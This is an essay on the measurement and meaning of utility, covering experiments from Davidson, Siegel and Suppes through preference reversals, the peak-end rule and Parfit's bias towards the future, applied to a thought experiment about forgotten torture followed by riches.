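Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, doubted that Mosteller and Nogee had measured utility on an interval scale. Mosteller and Nogee hadn't systematically tested the further preferences implied by the differences between the utilities they measured. They had also nearly always asked people to choose between gambling and not gambling, so any liking or dislike of gambling itself would have distorted the results.

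In 1954 the Stanford philosophers Davidson and Suppes and the psychologist Siegel tested nineteen male students, mostly by having them choose between two gambles with even chances. They couldn't use a coin, because students in the pilot tests often preferred to bet on heads. Instead they made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and the students were equally happy to bet on either.

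If a student is indifferent between a gamble that pays *w* or *x* and one that pays *y* or *z*, and all the chances are equal, then the chances cancel out and u(w) + u(x) = u(y) + u(z). The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4¢ and 1 to winning 6¢, and searched for the amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5.

For one student, an amount between 11¢ and 12¢ had a utility of 3. He then chose between a gamble that paid 6¢ or 11¢ and one that lost 4¢ or paid a larger prize. The utilities of 6¢ and 11¢ added up to about 1 + 3 = 4. Losing 4¢ had a utility of −1, so the second gamble would be equally good when the larger prize had a utility of about 5. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have switched to the second gamble when the larger prize reached 21¢. This student switched when it was between 14¢ and 18¢, so he was keener on the larger prize than its cash value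 would suggest.

Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the consistency checks. Two of the others didn't like gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that their choices were erratic. Davidson and colleagues tested eight students again a few days to several weeks later, and two of these a third time. The old and new estimates of the amounts overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons, and were identical in 23 of those 42. Four of the six that didn't overlap came from one student who had some difficulty with English.

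Seven students also bet on a four-sided die, which let the experimenters measure how likely the students thought a given face was. Five gave consistent answers, and four of those five bet as if the chance was less than 1/4, although the experimenters had told them the die was fair. This conflicted with Mosteller and Nogee's assumption that people take stated odds at face value.

These results are good evidence that some people have stable preferences, but only between gambles in which they could lose at most 35¢ or win at most 50¢. Early in 1955 Davidson and Suppes repeated the experiment with seven music students and classical records instead of money. According to Moscati, so many choices were intransitive that it was hard even to rank the records, probably because they seemed too similar. Money makes consistency easier, since everybody knows that 12¢ is better than 11¢, but nobody has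 such a simple rule for comparing torture followed by riches with other outcomes.

The experiments don't favour either view of utility over the other. A realist will say they measured desires, and a constructivist will say they found consistent patterns worth summarising. Economists at the time leaned towards the constructivist reading. Lenfant, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, quotes Robert Strotz's 1953 remark that measurement is "always invented and never discovered".

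### Two questions that should have one answer

In *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (2017), Moscati finds that the confidence of the 1950s had turned into scepticism by the mid-1970s. One reason was that different ways of measuring the same person's utilities gave different results. Another was that people's choices kept violating the axioms of expected utility theory. For example, in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects made the Allais choices, which appear to violate the independence axiom (*Descriptive Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017).

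Suppose we want to measure the utility of $400 on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1. In the *certainty-equivalence* method, we name a chance of winning $1,000 and ask what guaranteed sum would be equally good. In the *probability-equivalence* method, we name the $400 and ask what chance of winning $1,000 would be equally good. Someone who answers "$400" to the first question when the chance is 40% should answer "40%" to the second.

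Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question and found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. The answers should match under any theory that gives each gamble a fixed value, including theories that allow people to distort probabilities, so the inconsistencies violate more than expected utility.

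They concluded that random errors couldn't explain the pattern, but that a change in the person's reference point could. When we offer someone $400 for certain and ask what chance of $1,000 would be as good, they may start to think of the $400 as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain $600 and a risk of losing $400.

We can work out how large this effect might be. Imagine a woman who values money in proportion to its amount, but minds a loss 2.25 times as much as she enjoys an equal gain. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this figure for the typical person in 1992. If we ask her what sum is as good as a 40% chance of $1,000, she thinks only about gains and says $400. If we ask her what chance of $1,000 is as good as $400, and she thinks of the $400 as hers, her answer p has to satisfy

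600p = 2.25 × 400 × (1 − p),

so p = 0.6.

| Question | Her answer | Utility of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| What sum is as good as a 40% chance of $1,000? | $400 | 0.4 |
| What chance of $1,000 is as good as $400? | 60% | 0.6 |

The two answers give her different utility functions. If she has to choose between $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000, she should take the gamble according to the first and the $400 according to the second.

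The_Duck asks what chance of hell someone would accept, which is a probability-equivalence question. Suppose the person answering minds losses 2.25 times as much as gains and thinks of the hell as a loss from the status quo. Then a break-even chance of 1/101 implies a utility of about −44 for torture-then-riches, instead of −100.

Differences like this can matter in medicine, where doctors and health economists use utilities to compare treatments. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite an earlier study in which the utility of one state of health ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on how it was measured. On this scale, death has a utility of 0 and full health 1. Suppose an operation has a 70% chance of restoring a patient in this state to full health and a 30% chance of killing them. Its expected utility is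 0.70, so the patient should have the operation if the utility of their present health is 0.48, but not if it is 0.80.

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed correcting people's answers for their attitudes to losses and their distortions of probability. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. If the correction is right, the inconsistent answers are evidence only against the uncorrected methods. A realist can say that the woman in the example has one utility for $400, and that the second question gives too high a figure for it.

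But the realist needs a reason to treat her dislike of losses as a distortion. If giving up the $400 and winning nothing would make her miserable, that outcome may be worse than never having had the $400, and both her answers may be accurate. The constructivist has a different problem, because if each answer expresses a preference, her preferences violate the axioms and she has no utility function to discover or construct.

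### Measuring utility without risk

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, tested the realist's claim more directly by comparing utilities from choices with utilities from introspection. They used answers from 47 economics students in France. Each student first considered two gambles, which paid in francs:

| | 1/3 chance | 2/3 chance |
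|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Second gamble | *x* | 1,000 |

The experimenters found the amount *x* that made the gambles equally good, replaced the 5,000 with it, and repeated the process. In each round, raising the 1/3 prize made up for lowering the 2/3 prize by 1,000 francs. The chances and the 1,000-franc reduction stayed the same, so each increase in the 1/3 prize must have added the same utility, even if the students distorted the probabilities. Six rounds gave equal steps in utility from 5,000 francs to an average of about 26,000.

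The students also made judgements that involved no risk. They chose amounts so that each step up seemed as big an improvement as the first step in the earlier sequence. On average, the two utility curves were similar, and the experimenters found no significant difference between them.

For 34 of the students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also measured utility with the certainty-equivalence method. The results agreed with the other two curves when the gambles had a 1/3 chance of the better prize, but not when they had a 2/3 chance. According to expected utility theory, a sum as good as a 2/3 chance of the top prize should have a utility of 0.67. But earlier studies had found that people typically treat a 2/3 chance as if it were about 0.51. With 0.51 in place of 0.67, all four curves matched.

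This is the best evidence for realism among these experiments. If utility were only a summary of preferences between gambles, we would have no reason to expect it to match judgements made without any gambles. A constructivist can reply that judgements about the sizes of improvements are preferences too, and that people make them consistently. But the realist can explain why the two match, by saying that both methods measure how much the students want the money.

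The evidence has weaknesses. The amounts were hypothetical, and the experimenters corrected for distorted probabilities using other people's data instead of measuring each student's distortion. The students might also have used the same rule of thumb for the first two tasks, although this wouldn't easily explain the match with the certainty-equivalence results. Another method, based only on comparisons between gambles, gave partly different utilities, and the correction made the difference larger.

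Other researchers dispute the correction itself. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) shows that people who obey expected utility theory, but whose preferences vary randomly, can appear to distort probabilities when we ask them what sure amount is worth as much to them as a gamble. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2011) found that expected utility did well except when an outcome was nearly certain, where it failed for about 40% of subjects. The paper rejected the usual explanation, that people distort probabilities, and favoured a direct preference for certainty. Such a preference would explain why *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) recommended comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure amounts.

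Researchers agree that the standard questions are unreliable, but they disagree about how to correct the answers. Economists were also slow to abandon expected utility, which according to Moscati remained their dominant model of decisions under risk until at least the 1990s.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an even more basic inconsistency in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 subjects priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

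These *preference reversals* are hard to reconcile with any ranking. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but values the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. Since they find the long shot exactly as good as $5, they should prefer the safe bet to $5. But they also find the safe bet exactly as good as $3.80, so they should prefer $3.80 to $5.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the subjects hadn't taken the task seriously. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money. They asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, drew an offer at random, and bought the bet if the offer met that price. Under this procedure, an expected-utility maximiser does best to state their true minimum. The reversals persisted. Among people who chose the safe bet, 70% put a higher price on the long shot when real money was at stake,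 compared with 56% when nothing depended on their answers.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated the cause in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money. If someone prices the long shot at $5 but would rather have $4 than the long shot, the price is too high. They found that most reversals came from people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth from intransitive choices. People probably start from the $16 prize when they set a price, and don't lower it enough to allow for the poor chance of winning.

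A realist can therefore blame the pricing question and keep the utilities. This is reasonable when the person's choices are all consistent with each other. Constructivists have a harder time dismissing the prices, especially if they define preference by what people do when real money is at stake, because people also sell bets for real money. They can build a utility function from direct choices alone, but they need to explain why those choices count and sales don't. They must either appeal to what the person really wants, as a realist would, or say they only want to predict one kind of behaviour.

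### Whether asking creates the preference

Slovic and others argued, more radically, that people often have no preference about an unfamiliar choice until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question makes prominent. Asking people to price a bet makes them think about money, while asking them to choose between bets makes them think about the chance of winning. On this view, people had no earlier preference for either answer to distort.

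Plott proposed the opposite view in the 1990s, that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Some evidence supports him. Moscati reports that when Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak asked two Yale students for the selling prices of gambles in 1964, the students' answers came closer to expected utility theory as they got used to the task. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that people who priced bets in a repeated auction showed preference reversals at first, but after five rounds their bids were generally consistent with their choices.

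But markets could also make people consistent by giving them prices to copy. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in 2003 and found signs that people adjusted their bids towards the prices they had just seen. If so, practice makes people agree with the market without uncovering what they already wanted. To tell these explanations apart, we can show similar groups different market prices and see whether they end up with the same values. Plott's view doesn't help someone decide how to answer Omega, who makes the offer only once.

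The claim that people construct *preferences* is different from constructivism about *utility*. The first is a psychological claim about when preferences come into existence, and the second is a philosophical claim about what utility numbers stand for. Even if someone had had the same preferences since childhood, a constructivist would say that their utilities only summarise those preferences. And a realist could say that a desire someone first forms when Omega makes the offer has a definite strength.

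If people do construct their preferences when asked, this counts against the realist view that utilities exist before we measure them. It is also a problem for constructivists, because a person could construct different preferences for different questions, and each set would give a different utility function. The_Duck's advice to decide what you prefer fits this psychology well, but it depends on the decision holding when the question changes.

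The most famous evidence that people construct their valuations is a series of experiments that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. In one, they asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

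In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and said whether they would listen to it again for a given payment, which was 10¢ for some and 50¢ for others. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The 50¢ group asked for about 60¢ on average, and the 10¢ group asked for about 40¢. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", because each person's prices were consistent with each other although the starting point was arbitrary.

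This effect has turned out to be much less reliable than it first seemed. If it were reliable, it would be especially damaging to the idea that consistent answers reveal a settled quantity, because a person could pass many of the usual tests and still have given entirely different numbers if the first question had been different. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods in 2012, and none on the prices of lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that wasn't statistically significant. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof tested a large sample with an obviously random price for a bottle of wine, and also found no effect.

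This evidence suggests that irrelevant numbers sometimes influence what people are willing to pay, but it doesn't show that valuations in general are arbitrary. The finding about lotteries matters most for utility functions, which come from preferences between lotteries. Preference reversals are better evidence that people construct preferences, because experimenters have reproduced them many times, including with real money.

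### Value signals in brains and language models

If utility is a real quantity, we might hope to find it in the brain and avoid all these questions. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired faster as the amount of one juice on offer increased. Others fired according to the value of the juice the monkey chose. If a monkey treated one drop of juice A as equal to three drops of juice B, these neurons responded about equally to either choice. The firing didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to look.

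A realist would expect something like this common scale for different goods. But the experimenters had to work out the rate of three drops to one from the monkey's choices, so the neurons didn't provide an independent measure of its desires. Padoa-Schioppa also found in 2009 that the firing adapts to the range of values on offer. A given amount of juice produces a different response when the other offers are larger, so we can't read a fixed utility from the firing rate alone. This doesn't show that the monkey's desires have no strength, because the rest of the brain might adjust for the change of scale.

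In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that brains may not normally compute economic values. An animal could instead learn directly which action to take in each situation, or compare options one feature at a time. The activity of neurons involved in this process could correlate with value without representing it, since valuable options also attract attention and affect what the animal is about to do. If Hayden and Niv are right, researchers looking for utility in the brain have mistaken this correlation for a representation of value.

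An experiment by Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues, published in 2020, makes that explanation less likely for choices between juices. They electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were considering their options. A weak current biased choices in the direction the experimenters had predicted by assuming that it raised the value of the offers, and a strong current made choices more erratic. So activity in the region affects choices rather than just accompanying them. Hayden and Niv could reply that disturbing any process that guides choice will change the result, but they would have to explain why the bias went in the predicted direction. They could also say that the monkeys had learned to compute values through long training in comparing juices, so the experiment wouldn't show that brains do so by default.

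Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, doubts that economists should base decision theory on a neural notion of utility, even if the brain has utility signals. He distinguishes three notions of utility that these debates mix up: the numbers that represent preferences, the quality of people's experiences, and what the brain computes. Finding one doesn't mean finding the others. For example, a brain signal could drive someone's choices without showing how much they enjoy the result or whether their preferences satisfy the axioms.

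The strongest neural results therefore count against constructivists who say that *nothing* in an agent corresponds to utility, but not against those who say only that economists don't need it. If Hayden and Niv are right, realists can't identify utility with a signal that the brain computes and compares. This would be less of a problem for functionalists, because a desire could play its role in producing choices even if no single group of neurons encoded its strength.

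Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and used a descendant of Thurstone's method to turn the frequencies into utilities. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and their choices between lotteries came closer to expected utility. In open-ended questions, they also more often picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The researchers could partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. But the method forces a choice, so it can produce numbers even where a model has no stable preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers to surveys about values changed with the format of the question. A constructivist can accept the fitted function as a summary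 of one kind of answer, but a realist needs evidence that the same utilities guide a model when nobody is asking it to compare outcomes. The sensitivity to format is a reason to doubt that they do, as it is for people.

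## How much torture that will be forgotten should count

Omega doesn't have these measurement problems, because Metus gave it the power to tell exactly how much the slaps hurt. But even perfect measurements of every moment wouldn't settle the choice between slaps with money and torture followed by riches, because we would still have to decide how much to count pain that the person won't remember.

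Suppose the torture lasts 30 days and each day has a value of −1,000. The person then lives another 14,600 days, or 40 years, and the money adds 2 to the value of each. A day of the life they would have had without Omega has a value of 0. The slaps with money are worth slightly more than 0, because of the extra cent. These numbers describe how good or bad the days feel, and don't come from anyone's preferences between lotteries.

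### Three rules for the same days

A commenter called Manfred, replying to Metus, thought the usual method was to add up the utility at each point in time. This gives

30 × (−1,000) + 14,600 × 2 = −30,000 + 29,200 = −800,

so the slaps win. Manfred admitted that people don't actually work like this. The result is also close. If the person lived another 400 days, the total would reach 0, and with 50 years of riches it would be +6,500. Someone who adds up every moment therefore has no objection to the torture as such, only to its price.

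Shmi, who was happy to take the hell and the money, cared most about the final outcome. If we count only the days after Omega erases the memories, torture-then-riches is worth 29,200 and beats the slaps. It would still win if the torture lasted 30 years. Metus had described this rule as choosing the option in which our future self will feel best, and the commenter DanielLC asked, "Which future self?" The person in hell is also a future self, and their suffering will be far more intense than the rich one's pleasure.

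Another problem for Shmi's rule is that death erases memories too. If pain counts for nothing once the memory is gone, being tortured to death is no worse than spending the same time in a coma and then dying, which hardly anyone believes.

A commenter called Morendil described a milder version, on which pain matters only if it leaves a memory or changes how the person later behaves. On this view, the person in hell loses only the 30 days they could have spent doing something pleasant and memorable. So it matters exactly what Omega deletes. Another commenter, Despard, pointed out that people with amnesia often keep unconscious likes and dislikes from events they can't recall. If a leftover dread lowered the value of each rich day from 2 to 1.5, the riches would be worth 21,900 instead of 29,200, and even Shmi would have to count that loss.

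Pentashagon thought that the tortured person should count as someone else. On this view, Omega is in effect offering to clone the person, torture the clone, destroy it, and pay the original. Pentashagon would rather take two slaps for no payment. The choice is then whether to harm another person for profit, and the answer depends on one's moral views. Someone who gives everybody's experiences equal weight gets −800 again. Someone who thinks it is worse to impose pain on others than to bear it might count the torture double and get −30,800.

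Parfit's experience with sleeping pills gives Pentashagon some support. *amnesia*, a page of quotations, includes his description of pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half. During that half-hour, he wrote, he was psychologically continuous with himself in the past but not with the person who would wake up in his bed. The same is true of someone on the tenth day of Omega's hell, who remembers making the choice. If memory is what connects us to our future selves, the person choosing is at least as closely connected to the one in hell as to the one with the money, and has good reason to be afraid.

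We can write all three rules as one formula. Let w be the weight of forgotten pain compared with other experiences. Torture-then-riches is then worth

29,200 − 30,000w.

| Rule | w | Torture-then-riches | 10% chance of it, otherwise the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up every moment | 1 | −800 | −80 |
| Count only the days after the memories are gone | 0 | 29,200 | 2,920 |
| Treat it as another person's pain and count it double | 2 | −30,800 | −3,080 |

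The first and third rules favour the slaps, and the second favours the riches. With these numbers, anyone who discounts forgotten pain by as little as 3% should choose the riches.

Each rule gives every outcome a single number, so an agent that ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers satisfies all four axioms, whichever rule it follows. The axioms therefore don't determine which value of w to use. Someone who sets w at 0 is a little like Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, but has a better defence, because forgetting a pain, unlike the day of the week it falls on, changes the rest of a person's life.

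### When it makes sense to add up moments

The axioms don't require us to add up the moments within an outcome, so adding them needs a separate argument. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) offer an informal one based on a series of painful daily injections. If the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two injections, then the total suffering is the sum of the separate pains.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) draws the distinction this argument needs, between *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and *experienced utility*, how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision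 utility for him but very different experienced utility. Someone who had been through Omega's hell and forgotten it would be in the same position. If they learned only from memory, Omega could repeat the offer every year and they would accept each time.

The theory starts with the *instant utility* of each moment, which has a natural zero point, when the moment feels neither good nor bad. The *total utility* of an experience has to meet three conditions.

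| Condition | What it means for Omega's offer |
|---|---|
| Adding a neutral period doesn't change the total | A month that feels neither good nor bad makes no difference |
| Making a moment feel better never lowers the total | Milder torture can't make the whole experience worse |
| Replacing one part with a better part raises the total | If 20 days of torture are better than 30, they are still better when riches follow |

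Any ranking that meets these conditions, plus a technical assumption about continuity, orders experiences by a sum over time (strictly, an integral, because time is continuous). The third condition means that nothing before or after a period can change how it compares with an alternative, so each period contributes separately to the total. The first means that a period contributes the same amount whenever it occurs, since moving it later only shifts some neutral time from after it to before it.

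These conditions assume only that we can rank moments and identify the neutral ones, so before adding, we have to convert each level of instant utility into a value, with 0 for neutral. A fourth condition lets us add up the instant utilities directly. It requires the ranking of two experiences to stay the same if we raise the instant utility of both by the same amount for the same length of time.

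If we accept the theory, the order of events doesn't matter, so torture at the end of a rich life would also give −800. The total is negative because a day of torture is 500 times as bad as a day of riches is good, while the riches last about 487 times as long as the torture. If a day of torture were only 450 times as bad, the total would be positive.

The theory also answers the question in Metus's footnote. Forgetting matters only through its effect on later moments. Suppose memories of the hell would have lowered the value of each rich day by 1. The total would then have been −30,000 + 14,600 = −15,400. Erasing the memories raises the total by 14,600, but the torture still counts for −30,000.

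Shmi would reject the third condition, because on Shmi's rule 20 days of forgotten torture are no better than 30. So would someone who thinks a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse. Kahneman and colleagues say their theory applies only when a separate value judgement has made experienced utility a relevant standard, and they don't claim that people who reject the condition are irrational. The_Duck could agree, and add that each person has to make that judgement for themselves.

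### Choosing the pain with the better memory

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people choose the experience with less pain or the one they remember as less painful. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed it to about 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but most students felt less pain as the water warmed. The order of the trials varied.

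The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Someone who wanted to minimise pain would never do this, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

The usual explanation is the *peak-end rule*, the idea that people judge a past experience by the average of its worst moment and its last. In the first experiment, 21 students reported a clear drop in pain as the water warmed up. Their average pain rating, on a scale from 0 to 14, was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the peak, the rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. Of these students, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students in the experiment felt little or no drop in pain, and they split almost evenly between the two trials.

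The researchers called the choice a mistake, and they had good evidence. Most students said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. The researchers also doubted that anyone would have kept their hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead. In other experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the short one. So we can criticise the students' choice without telling them what to care about, because they seem to have wanted less pain and misjudged which trial had less.

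*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) found a similar effect on memory in a trial of 682 hospital patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the examination. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

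| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory was small but clear, whereas the effect on behaviour is much less certain because the difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance. That difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, their reason for having the procedure and what the doctors found.

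Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, asks whether doctors may do this to patients outside an experiment. Patients who remember a procedure as less painful might come back for a test that saves their life. But patients would probably regard extra minutes of pain with no immediate medical benefit as an important decision, so Armitage thinks that doctors who don't tell them fail to respect their autonomy. Telling them might destroy the effect, but nobody has tested this. As with Omega's offer, though on a much smaller scale, a patient might refuse the extra minutes during the procedure even if they would later be glad of them.

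The peak-end rule has held up well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many studies and found that the peak and end of an experience have a large effect on how people judge it afterwards, larger than the effect of its length. But according to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, one study found that the effect weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. Another found that people judge a whole day mostly by its average moment and largely ignore how it ended.

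### Putting memories into the utility function

The students in the cold-water experiment misjudged their pain. But someone could know exactly how much each trial would hurt and still choose the longer one because they wanted the better memory. Minardi and Savochkin (2023) prove in *Time for Memorable Consumption* that such a person can be consistent.

In their model, a life is a series of periods, and the agent ranks lotteries between whole lives before the first period begins. If fₜ is what happens in period t, a life that lasts T periods has the value

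V = Σ βᵗ · [u(fₜ) + M(fₜ₋₁, …, f₀)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

Here u is the value of what happens at the time, and M, which can be positive or negative, is the value of remembering everything that happened earlier. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1, so later periods count for less.

The theorem states that a complete and transitive ranking has this form if and only if it satisfies seven axioms. Most are standard, including independence and continuity, but two are about memory. The first of these two requires that the agent's preferences about the last period don't depend on what came before. The second requires that if an improvement in the last period makes up for a worse past, a further improvement of the same size would too. Both concern the last period because the agent has no time left to remember it.

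We can also use the last period to separate the value of an experience from the value of remembering it. A life consisting only of experience c is worth u(c). If a neutral period follows, the life is worth u(c) + β·M(c), and the difference must come from the memory. For example, suppose a day of torture is worth −1,000 if the person dies right after it and −1,090 if they live through one more, otherwise neutral, day. If β is close enough to 1 to ignore, remembering the torture makes that second day worth −90. The agent's preferences determine β exactly, and determine u and M up to multiplying both by the same positive number.

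Suppose that for some student the extra 30 seconds in the water have a value of −2, but the better memory of the trial is worth 1 on each of the next five days. The longer trial is then better by 3 (again ignoring β), so choosing it isn't a mistake. The 1993 experimenters considered this explanation and rejected it for their own subjects, who didn't seem willing to suffer for a better memory. A student who was willing would pass every test of consistency.

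We can describe Omega's offer in the same way, but with no negative utility for the memory, because Omega erases it. If u is −1,000 for each day of torture and 2 for each day of riches, the agent should refuse. Discounting strengthens the case for refusing. If β is 0.9999 per day, the torture still counts for almost −30,000, while the riches count for only about 15,300 because most of them are years away. However, the theorem doesn't require u to match how an experience feels. An agent could assign a u of 0 to torture it will forget, satisfy all the axioms, and accept the offer.

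The model also assumes that the agent judges every possible life in advance, from a single point of view, and knows what each experience and memory will be like. It doesn't cover people who change their minds about a pain once it is over.

### Pain behind and pain ahead

Parfit thought that nearly all of us change our minds in this way. *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of Their Occurrence* retells his best-known example, in which a patient needs an operation that is safe but extremely painful. The surgeons can't use an anaesthetic, so the hospital gives patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the operation. The patient wakes up and asks a nurse whether the operation is over. The nurse can't remember whether this is the patient who has already had a ten-hour operation, the longest of its kind ever performed, or the one who is about to have a one-hour operation.

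Parfit expected us to hope that we had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. Yet if we had to choose between the operations a week earlier, we would surely pick the shorter one. The only difference is that the longer operation would now be in the past. Parfit (1984) called this the bias towards the future, and it makes us want our pains to be in the past and our pleasures in the future.

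The bias explains why the riches in Omega's offer look so good once the hell is over. If people woke up unsure whether they had been through hell and were now rich, or had only been slapped, most would probably hope it was the hell. But the person facing Omega has to choose while the hell is still ahead, unlike the patient in Parfit's example, who is only hoping for one piece of news rather than another.

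In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared these two points of view by asking 325 adults to imagine having a brain disease that comes in two forms. The treatment for one form involves an hour of intense pain that the patient will remember from the next day on. The treatment for the other involves ten hours of equally intense pain that the patient will never remember. Both treatments always work and neither does lasting harm. Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it was already over but they didn't yet know which one they had received.

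Of the 163 people looking ahead, 19 preferred the ten forgotten hours, compared with 55 of the 162 looking back. Among those looking back, 33 of the 81 asked what news they hoped to hear preferred the forgotten hours, as did 22 of the 81 asked which patient they would rather be. The difference between the two questions wasn't statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 89 people, covered only past pain and allowed them to have no preference. The remembered hour was preferred by 42 people and the ten forgotten hours by 29, while 18 had no preference. The researchers then asked the 29 how long the forgotten pain would have to last before they changed their minds. About 60% switched by 25 hours, but around a quarter, or about 8% of the whole group, said they never would. Very few people, then, treated forgotten past pain as if it counted for nothing. When asked for their reasons, 10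 of the 29 said that if they couldn't remember the pain, in some sense it hadn't happened to them, which is close to Pentashagon's view.

The first experiment is good evidence that most people don't share Shmi's attitude when forgotten pain is still ahead of them. It doesn't show how much weight they give the pain itself, because they may also have wanted to avoid the greater dread of expecting ten hours of pain rather than one. Participants also weren't offered a fortune, and someone could prefer an hour of pain to ten forgotten hours and still take 30 days of forgotten torture for enough money.

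### Before, during and after

The_Duck's two agents, who assigned utilities of −100 and +50 to torture followed by riches, could be the same person at different times. Before the torture, this person will accept only a very small risk of it. During the torture, they desperately wish they had chosen the slaps. Afterwards they are rich, remember nothing, and wouldn't want to undo their choice.

| When we ask | Torture-then-riches | Status quo | Slaps with money |
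|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −100 | 0 | 1 |
| During | −1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| After | 50 | 0 | 1 |

The person can satisfy all the axioms at each time, so we have three utility functions, each of which accurately represents their preferences at the time we ask. Averaging them doesn't help, because the result would depend on how we compared their scales.

We can learn how bad torture is from what people want while it is happening, but their wishes at that moment are a poor guide to how much 40 good years are worth in comparison. Only then do they have first-hand knowledge of the pain, but extreme pain leaves little room for thinking about anything else. Patients halfway through an operation without anaesthetic might beg the surgeon to stop, even if it was going to save their lives, and we wouldn't normally conclude that they should never have had it.

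The person's preference afterwards is even less reliable, because they then have all the benefits and no memory of the torture. They would be just as pleased if the torture had lasted 30 years, provided that Omega had erased it all. If their approval were enough to justify the torture, Omega could justify doing anything to anyone by deleting the memory and giving them some money.

A commenter called Irgy thought that none of these points of view should be decisive. People on a tropical holiday will say it was worth the extra shifts they worked to pay for it, but if they had taken the holiday first and were now working the shifts, they might say the opposite. Irgy concluded that our future selves have a different bias from our present selves, not better judgment, and that we need a "timeless" version of ourselves to judge.

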